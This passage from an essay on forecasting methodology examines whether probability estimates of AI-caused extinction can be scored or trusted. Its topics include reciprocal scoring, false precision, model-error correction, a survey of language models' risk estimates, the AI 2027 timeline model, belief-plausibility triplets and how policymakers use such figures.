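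Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor introduce the problem with one person who puts AI risk at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. Suppose the first person gives 1% to 300 unrelated events that really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a few hundred questions would be enough to detect a habit of overstating tiny risks ten-thousandfold.

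The test is mathematically possible, but that doesn't mean anyone has run it. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts for tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence. But according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, those forecasts covered just over 500 events, and a thousand people forecasting one event still produce only one outcome. A tournament about rare events would need perhaps twice as many events, all very unlikely, and more still if they tended to happen together, as bank failures do. Real forecasters also make other kinds of errors, so it would take even more events to tell F from G.

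A forecaster who isn't sure of the right probability gets the best expected log score by reporting the mean of the figures she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score gives her a reason to overstate small risks by choosing a figure from the higher end of her range, because the penalty for saying zero can be infinite and the penalty for exaggerating is small. But if she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she does best by saying 5.05%, and would get a worse expected score by saying 10%. Her answer may look alarmist, but the mean is the right number for a bet or an insurance premium, as it was for the 64 ships.

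### The events that nobody can score

The corrected calculation helps with rare events in general, but not with extinction. If 3% is the wrong estimate and 0.38% is the right one, we could probably detect the error from about a hundred comparable events, because if each had a 3% chance of happening, there would be only about a 5% chance that none did. But humanity can go extinct only once, and its survival until 2100 would be likely under both estimates.

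A modeller could try to judge the forecasters by their record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe it, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is just as remote from anything forecasters have practised on. A forecaster might pass the thousand-question test on bank failures and coups and still be badly wrong about superintelligence. More data of the usual kind therefore wouldn't resolve this objection, which makes it stronger than the one about scores.

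A good record on AI benchmark questions gives a modeller some reason to trust a person's estimate for Carlsmith's first premise, about when it becomes possible to build powerful AI systems, because the tournament has already scored people on similar questions. It gives very little reason to trust the same person's estimate for his fifth premise, about whether such systems would permanently disempower humanity, because nobody has scored forecasts on anything like it.

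Superforecasters' track records are also limited to short-range questions, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock defend their methods without assuming that skill extends decades ahead, arguing that better forecasts would be worth having even if the gains were confined to the next one to five years. On that view, a tournament can warn officials about near-term risks, but its figures for 2100 have to be judged by the arguments behind them.

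### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The tournament used reciprocal scoring because the outcomes were not available. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other team to research the question properly, the best way to predict its median is to research the question too.

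Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if the other two know that one forecaster always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

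In June 2021, researchers tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that prizes depended on accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) that prizes depended on matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that prizes would be awarded at random. On a standardised measure where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. When the researchers counted people's full ranges as well as their central estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. The 17 superforecasters who took the same survey did much better than all three groups on the main measure, with a median error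 of −0.87.

This is good evidence that the method makes people put in effort. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because participants were forecasting less than four weeks ahead and could look up the current price of oil.

The mathematical case for the method has a similar limit. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, which depends on the prize. If T is her estimate of the truth and M is what she expects the others to say on average, her best forecast is

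(αT + πM)/(α + π).

The model assumes that each forecaster gets an independent and unbiased signal of the truth, so T and M are the same and she reports what she believes. Suppose instead that the rest of the field shares a mistake. She is convinced that a risk is 2%, knows that everyone else will say 10%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is then (2 + 9 × 10)/10, or 9.2%, so the scoring gives her a reason to repeat most of an error she has spotted. If everyone else underestimates the risk, the scoring gives her a reason to lower her forecast in the same way.

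Karger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article might ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. They reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the prize depends on the other team's median, so a member who finds the article also has to convince a good part of the team. In the tournament, people argued for months without convincing many others.

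Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more work brings anyone closer to the truth about AI risk, because they see so little evidence to draw on. They add that the tournament has published its medians. Participants in a later round can start from 3% and 0.38% and adjust slightly, so the estimates could converge without anyone having learned anything.

The tournament's forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the equivalent fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting events, these figures deserve more weight than the overall medians. Hadshar mentions some evidence that the two skills go together over short periods, but also suggests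 that the superforecasters' scores may reflect familiarity with one another. They scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years. The institute plans to compare people's accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. It used reciprocal scoring only for dates after 2030, so the 2050 questions will be the tournament's first direct test of whether the people who best predicted their colleagues' long-range forecasts also made the best ones.

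## Recognising false precision and stating ignorance

An estimate of extinction risk is falsely precise when someone states it more exactly than the evidence supports. Readers can often spot this even though they cannot check the estimate against a record of extinctions. The estimate may have too many digits or too narrow a range, or its range may leave out the chance that the whole model is wrong.

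### Digits, ranges and models

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1376%, which he reported as 5%. All six are multiples of five percentage points, so each could stand for a figure up to 2.5 points higher or lower. The product would be 3.9% with every figure at the bottom of its range and 6.6% with every figure at the top, so rounding in the inputs alone makes the second digit meaningless.

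Reporting "4% to 7%" would remove the excess digits, but the range would still be much too narrow. It accounts only for rounding, while the reviewers who had read Carlsmith's argument gave overall probabilities from far below 0.001% to more than 77%.

A model based on plenty of data can also give a range that is too narrow, because the range assumes that the model is right. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the computational physicist who blogs as titotal, describes a trend that researchers fitted to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending the trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a chance of 3 in a billion over 50 years. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. A range based on how closely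 the recorded attacks fit the trend would not include that possibility.

### The chance that the model is wrong

A scientist who calculates a very small risk has calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the other case:

P(X) = P(X given model right) × P(right) + P(X given model wrong) × P(wrong).

Suppose a model estimates the risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the model contains a serious error, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%. That is about 50 times the model's estimate, and 98% of it comes from the possibility of error, so refining the model's parameters would hardly change the overall risk.

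Ord and colleagues look for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation behind an estimate. Lord Kelvin had the wrong theory when he estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left one lithium reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric.

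About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed, mostly through rounding and copying mistakes. Models of AI risk have similar flaws. For example, Baum and colleagues define containment inconsistently in their model, which could change Bostrom's total from 0.51 to 0.34.

A safety study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States, put the chance of one kind of planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, far larger than the risk the study was estimating. The argument did have a flaw. It relied on the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. A flawed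 argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean the danger is real, though. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this one, after the collider had been running for five years, their new bound was lower, at one in a trillion.

Physicists sometimes quote much smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody made a mistake is bound to be greater than that.

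The correction matters much less for larger estimates. With the same 10% chance of error and 5% risk in that case, the results are:

| Model's result | After allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.51% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 5% |
| 20% | 18.5% |
| 95% | 86% |

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Allowing for the chance that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong would therefore change most of them little. It would matter more for very small estimates, such as David Thorstad's 0.00002% for Carlsmith's argument. If there is one chance in a thousand that Carlsmith's premises are the wrong way to divide up the problem, and the risk is 1% in that case, the total risk is at least 0.001%, or 50 times Thorstad's figure.

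The weakest number in the calculation is the risk if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it should be, and a cautious-sounding guess can be far too high. titotal imagines asking Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to go below 5%, but the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Someone who enters 5% for the risk if a model fails may be overestimating it in the same way.

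In the first example, a 1% chance of error and a 1% risk in that case would give a total risk of 0.02%. A 20% chance of error and a 10% risk would give 2%. The result depends on numbers nobody has studied, so the formula can't give a better point estimate than the model did. It does show that 0.01% is too low under both sets of assumptions.

A second, independent argument is the best remedy. If two models each give a risk of 0.01%, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%, and the estimate of the overall risk falls from 0.5% to 0.06%. The second model doesn't help if it shares the first one's mistake.

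### Agreement among 241 language models

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk repeated the question five times at every reasoning level a model offered.

| | Language models | AI researchers (2023) |
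|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

If we treated the models as independent experts, their average would look precise, with a standard error of 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 percentage points, and a 95% interval from about 9.6% to 10.8%.

Kauk doesn't regard the models' answers as independent. The models probably repeat an average of what people have written, including published surveys, modified by the training developers use to shape the models' behaviour. In 18% of the explanations, they mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk warns that language models may therefore give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

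Shared errors reduce the value of extra answers. If the errors of n estimates have an average correlation r with one another, and are otherwise similar in size, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. With r = 0.1, the 241 models are worth about ten independent ones, and with r = 0.5 they are worth two. Nobody can work out r from how closely the models agree, because an error they all share doesn't add to the spread.

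Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Reasoning for longer barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the intervals. Kauk suggests that more capable models may have better information about their own abilities, but doesn't claim to have shown it. Newer models' estimates are also closer together, which could come from better information or from more shared training data. One test would be to train models on data that excludes published estimates and repeat the questions.

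Experts can create the same kind of agreement by adjusting their answers towards published estimates, so a modeller should ask which estimates they had seen before they gave their own.

### When rounding loses information

Rounding more heavily or using words instead of numbers reduces false precision, but it can also obscure the estimate. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, US military chiefs thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", and he took that as encouragement.

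*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measures how much accuracy forecasts lose when they are rounded. It uses 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world events. Each forecast was rounded to the middle of a category and scored again. The table shows the median increase in the Brier penalty after rounding.

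| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 22.1% | 141.7% |
| Three | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Seven, from US intelligence guidelines | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their penalties were already small. If a superforecaster gives 97% to an event that happens, rounding to 83% makes the penalty about 31 times as large, though 83% was still a good forecast. Even so, the results are strong evidence against the view that numerical forecasts of world politics contain no more information than a few vague phrases. The average superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 categories of probability.

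Much of this may not apply to AI catastrophe. People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show whether precision helps in forecasts several years ahead. Forecasters who had answered more questions also gained more from precision. This may partly reflect practice, and nobody has had comparable practice at forecasting human extinction.

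The results for extreme probabilities are mixed. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which uses forecasts to warn of mass killings, that precision helped especially with very rare events. Rounding estimates below 14% or above 86% into the seven equal categories raised the median penalty for superforecasters by 32%. But for forecasters as a whole, it lowered the median penalty by 0.5% under the Brier score and improved the median log score by 7.5%. Most people's extreme forecasts were apparently too extreme, so rounding corrected some of them.

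Seven equal categories would also be a poor choice for existential risk. The lowest would run from 0% to 14%, so the tournament medians of 0.38% and 3% would both be rounded to 7%. This would erase an eightfold disagreement and make both groups seem more worried than they are. The evidence from geopolitics supports keeping numbers, and probably distinguishing 0.38% from 3%, but it doesn't support distinguishing 3.1% from 3.4%.

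### A timeline model examined by outsiders

*AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its writers thought 2027 was plausible, but none gave it as a median forecast. They also published the code of a model that forecasts when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and at a thirtieth of the cost. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examines the code and objects to both the model's structure and its numbers.

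One version of the model follows AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that AI completes 80% of the time. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles after 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of roughly 40% to steady doubling and another 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out the equation for the faster curve, which is equivalent to

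H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)),

where H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the reduction, here 0.1. The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α. With these values that happens after 45 months, however short the horizon was at the start.

The next table shows how long the equation gives for the horizon to reach ten years of work, the level the forecaster Eli Lifland required for a superhuman coder. It counts 2,000 hours as a year's work and omits the model's allowance for AI speeding up research.

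| Reduction per doubling | Starting at 15 minutes | Starting at 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (steady doubling) | 73 months | 234 months |
| 5% | 51 months | 84 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

With the 10% reduction, an AI that starts 60 billion times less capable by this measure arrives only eight months later. When a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, the most common arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median was 2035. A more practical problem, shown in the first column, is that the result depends heavily on α, which the original simulation fixed at 10% in every run on the faster curve. It also fixed the starting horizon. The published range was therefore too narrow even if the forecasters had chosen the right kind of curve.

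Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and agreed to several changes. He withdrew an argument that companies now release models sooner after training; titotal had shown that this would, if anything, suggest slower progress. His updated model also included uncertainty about α. He still disagreed with titotal about method, and titotal thought most of the objections also applied to the new version. In general, the forecasters defended their work by saying that they knew of no better model, and that publishing a flawed one lets others criticise and improve it.

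Other outsiders took different sides. *The practical value of flawed models* defends the use of imperfect models, although its writer had distrusted the faster curve and set its probability to about zero in the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That objection has some merit, because a year of data would hardly distinguish the two curves. After 12 months, steady doubling gives a horizon of 1.6 hours and the faster curve gives 1.9 hours. After 24 months, they give 10 hours and 38 hours. But if the data can't yet show which curve is right, the model needs to include a wide range of curves, which supports titotal's main point.

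### Five tests for a reader

A reader can try the same kinds of changes on almost any estimate.

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round the inputs | Move Carlsmith's six probabilities by up to 2.5 points | 5% becomes 3.9% to 6.6% |
| Swap the structure | Ask Vera what survival requires instead of what catastrophe requires | 5% becomes 36% |
| Reverse the framing | Ask the public for odds instead of a percentage | 5% becomes 1 in 15 million |
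| Remove one expert | Drop the highest of three answers: 0.1%, 1% and 20% | The mean falls from 7% to 0.55% |
| Ask what observation would change the figure | Compare the two *AI 2027* curves after one year and after two | Almost no difference, then a fourfold one |

As mentioned in the previous section, the public's estimates of extinction risk dropped when the question was framed differently. The median for extinction caused by AI fell almost as far, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Before asking for odds, the Forecasting Research Institute gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has just seen or has in mind. The institute changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but at least one set of answers must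 be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

When Vera's estimates fail a test, a narrow range around either one is unjustified until she can explain why they differ. The failure doesn't show which is right, and her 36% may be worse than her 5%. Only the last test involves evidence from outside the model. Someone who can't name any observation that would move her estimate from 5% to 10% or 2% may be expressing a feeling about AI as a number.

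### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn proposes stating ignorance as a separate number. In his die example, someone has seen three of the six faces, one with a star and two blank. The evidence can then answer three different questions:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One face in six certainly has one, so the *Belief* is 1/6.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Only two faces rule it out, so the *Plausibility* is 4/6.
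- How likely is a star? A third of the faces she has seen have one, so 1/3 is a reasonable guess.

Lohn writes such a judgement as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty of catastrophe, N is the certainty of no catastrophe and I is the remaining ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I. For the die, with a star in place of catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by dividing C by C + N, which ignores I.

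He then returns to the skeptics and the concerned group, who began the Forecasting Research Institute's project with medians of 0.1% and 25%. These triplets would produce the same figures:

| | C (Belief) | N | I | Plausibility | C/(C + N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

The concerned group's and the skeptics' probabilities differ 250-fold, but their Belief is identical. If the triplets were accurate, the two groups would agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe but disagree on the case against it and on how much is unknown. Lohn says only that this is mathematically possible, since nobody asked the participants for triplets. Given the arguments each group found convincing, he thinks it more likely that the concerned group had a higher C and the skeptics a higher N.

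### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Before combining their estimates, an analyst has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance or certainty that no catastrophe will happen.

If the experts' probabilities are treated as degrees of certainty, the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying each expert's certainty of catastrophe by the other's certainty of no catastrophe, then adding the results, gives a conflict of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.29. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. *Yager's rule* adds the conflict to ignorance, giving [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29, giving [0.042, 0.958, 0].

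Lohn also tries an intermediate case, in which the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
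| Certainty, but experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief ranges from 0.03 to 0.32, although both experts' figures stay the same throughout. The choice of rule matters much less than what the remainder means, which only the experts can explain. An analyst who has only their probabilities shouldn't use this method.

Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. When the remainder is ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is higher than either expert's own 0.15 or 0.2. With 20 experts who are each 15% certain, it would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 0.96. With Kauk's 241 language models at 10% each, it would be almost exactly 1. If the remainder were certainty of no catastrophe, Dempster's rule would give a Belief of practically zero for the same 241 answers.

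Lohn recommends another method, *logarithmic pooling*, for experts who have read the same evidence. It raises each expert's values to a power, multiplies the corresponding values together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, it combines two experts' intermediate triplets, [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], into about [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which lies between them. Most experts on AI risk have read many of the same arguments, so this is usually the safer choice.

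### Turning a triplet back into a probability

Lohn's conversion rule works well for the die if the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. An alternative is to split the ignorance, I, equally between the two outcomes, which gives a probability of C + I/2.

| Triplet | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 42% |
| Skeptics: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 25% | 50% |
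| No ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% |
| No evidence against: [0.15, 0, 0.85] | 100% | 57.5% |
| Total ignorance: [0, 0, 1] | undefined | 50% |

The fifth row shows a serious problem with Lohn's rule. It treats an expert who has slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance as certain that catastrophe will happen. Splitting ignorance equally between the outcomes avoids that, but it gives someone who knows nothing about a danger a 50% chance of catastrophe, which is Ed's mistake on a larger scale. The result also depends on how the modeller lists the outcomes, because if she counts extinction and loss of control separately, total ignorance gives a two-thirds chance of catastrophe.

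Under the equal split, the 250-fold gap between the two groups shrinks to twofold. Different triplets could restore it, such as [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the skeptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned group. The two groups would still have equal Belief, so Lohn's main point doesn't depend on his conversion rule. But the skeptics' ignorance would fall from half to 0.1%, because under an equal split anyone who gives a probability of 0.1% can claim at most 0.2% ignorance.

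Lohn's two questions, about how strong the evidence is on each side, are more useful than his arithmetic. The answers could show whether a skeptic who says 0.1% has strong reasons to expect safety or has simply seen no good argument for danger. But triplets are no easier to check against outcomes than probabilities are, and Lohn admits that both are attempts to quantify the unknowable. A figure such as 0.4995 can have too many digits whether it describes Belief or probability.

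### Bands or intervals

A modeller who wants to keep ordinary probabilities can show how rough they are with intervals or bands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* compares two approaches. In SaferAI's, experts give a best guess and a range. The one that Wisakanto and colleagues proposed in 2025 sorts likelihoods into bands that span orders of magnitude, and combines the bands with levels of harm in a ten-level scale.

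Suppose a risk is the product of three probabilities, each between 1% and 10%. If 1% and 10% are firm limits, the product could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 0.1%, a thousandfold range. If they are instead the ends of 90% intervals, the errors are independent, and the logarithm of each probability is normally distributed, the product has a 90% interval of about 0.0004% to 0.02%. This interval is narrower because the three probabilities are unlikely to all be near the same end of their ranges. If one mistaken assumption affects all three, the interval should be as wide as the thousandfold range.

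Intervals use more of what an expert knows, so they suit parameters with some data behind them, such as the damage from a ransomware attack. Bands are easier for an expert to provide and make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement. But estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall into different bands despite being almost the same, while 1.1% and 9% fall into the same band.

Bands that each cover a factor of ten also work badly for high probabilities. Carlsmith gave his fifth premise 40%, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave it 95%. Both estimates would fall in the band from 10% to 100%, which would hide a large disagreement about whether humanity could recover. Bands defined by odds would separate these estimates, since 40% is odds of 2 to 3 and 95% is odds of 19 to 1. They would also separate 5% from 60%, and 0.38% from 3%, without suggesting that anyone can tell 3.1% from 3.4%.

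## Using the results in policy

Officials can use an estimate of AI risk to signal concern, set priorities, compare the costs and benefits of a measure, or enforce a limit. A range of 1% to 10% may be far too wide for one of these uses and more precise than another requires.

| Use | What officials need to know | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling concern | Whether informed people take the danger seriously | Very little |
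| Setting priorities | Which dangers deserve attention first | The right ranking |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Whether a measure's benefits exceed its cost | Enough to tell which side of the break-even point the risk is on |
| Enforcing a limit | Whether a developer has exceeded it | Enough for two independent assessors to reach the same verdict |

Signaling concern about AI risk may not require a number. The Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but gave no probability.

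A ranking of risks can be correct even when the estimates are far off, as long as they are all too high or all too low by a similar factor. If a foundation puts three AI risks at 6%, 2% and 0.5%, and each figure is five times too high, the order is still right. The errors are less likely to be similar when a government compares AI with asteroids, because the two estimates come from different kinds of evidence. Ranking risks by size also doesn't show where an extra million dollars would reduce risk the most.

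Enforcement is the most demanding use of risk estimates. If the legal limit is 1%, and one competent assessor estimates the risk at 0.7% and another at 1.4%, a developer will hire the first and dispute the second's findings.

### The case against probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of existential risk may be useful to academics and companies, and object only to governments relying on them. They argue that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and that it shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly. This would burden the people and companies who benefit from open models, and officials would have to tell them where the probability came from.

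Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability estimate. One is to count similar cases from the past. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

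Another way to estimate a probability is to deduce it from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power artificial general intelligence will need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

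That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in the 2022 tournament, the risk estimates of the most worried quarter of AI experts were at least 100 times as high as those of the least worried quarter of superforecasters. They also read the participants' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer, and no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster.

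Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers don't use these numbers quantitatively. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than the risk they would associate with that label. In their account, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague impressions.

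Khan's remark can also support the opposite conclusion. If she had called herself an optimist without giving a number, nobody would have learned that she accepted a risk close to that of one round of Russian roulette. The misunderstanding became visible because she gave a number, and Narayanan and Kapoor needed another number to show how large it was.

One of the 2024 essay's supporting claims has become weaker since publication, though as of June 2026 the online version had no note of any revision. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who uses such estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that forecasting specialists do better than subject experts. But in the tournament's first results, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

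### What the critics' critics say

In the essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect to increase existential risk. That expectation is itself a judgement about an unprecedented event, with no reference class to support it. Several readers rightly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, that is no more a reason to leave AI alone than to restrict it. Another reader complained that the essay ignores the possibly enormous costs of restricting AI.

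One reader imagined reliable news that aliens will reach Earth in 20 years, with no further details. A government would have no past case or theory for judging how dangerous they were, but few people would conclude that it should do nothing. Whatever it spent on preparing would imply a rough view of the danger, even if no official wrote it down.

Forecasters also defend the numbers because they show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion. Newspapers in those weeks ran confident articles on both sides. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it applies less well to AI catastrophe, where forecasters have no evidence comparable to troop movements and will not find out within weeks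 whether they were right.

Numbers also make it possible to catch contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times her present estimate.

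Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments instead choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are attractive where they exist, but this is a very strict test to apply to every policy. If the risk is practically zero, a policy's other benefits have to outweigh all its drawbacks, and fire insurance would fail that test. One reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

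### When the probability changes the decision

Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the loss from a catastrophe that would otherwise cost 1,000. If the catastrophe has probability p, the measure saves 0.5 × p × 1,000 units on average. In general, a measure that costs c and removes a fraction r of a loss L is worth its cost when

p > c/(r × L).

If a measure costs 1 unit and halves the risk of losing 1,000 units, it breaks even when the risk is 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate, the skeptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The measure's expected savings are therefore 0.6 units by the skeptics' estimate, which is less than it costs, and 100 units by the concerned group's. But if the loss were 2,000 units, the break-even point would fall to 0.1% and both groups should support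 the measure, even though one estimate is about 167 times the other.

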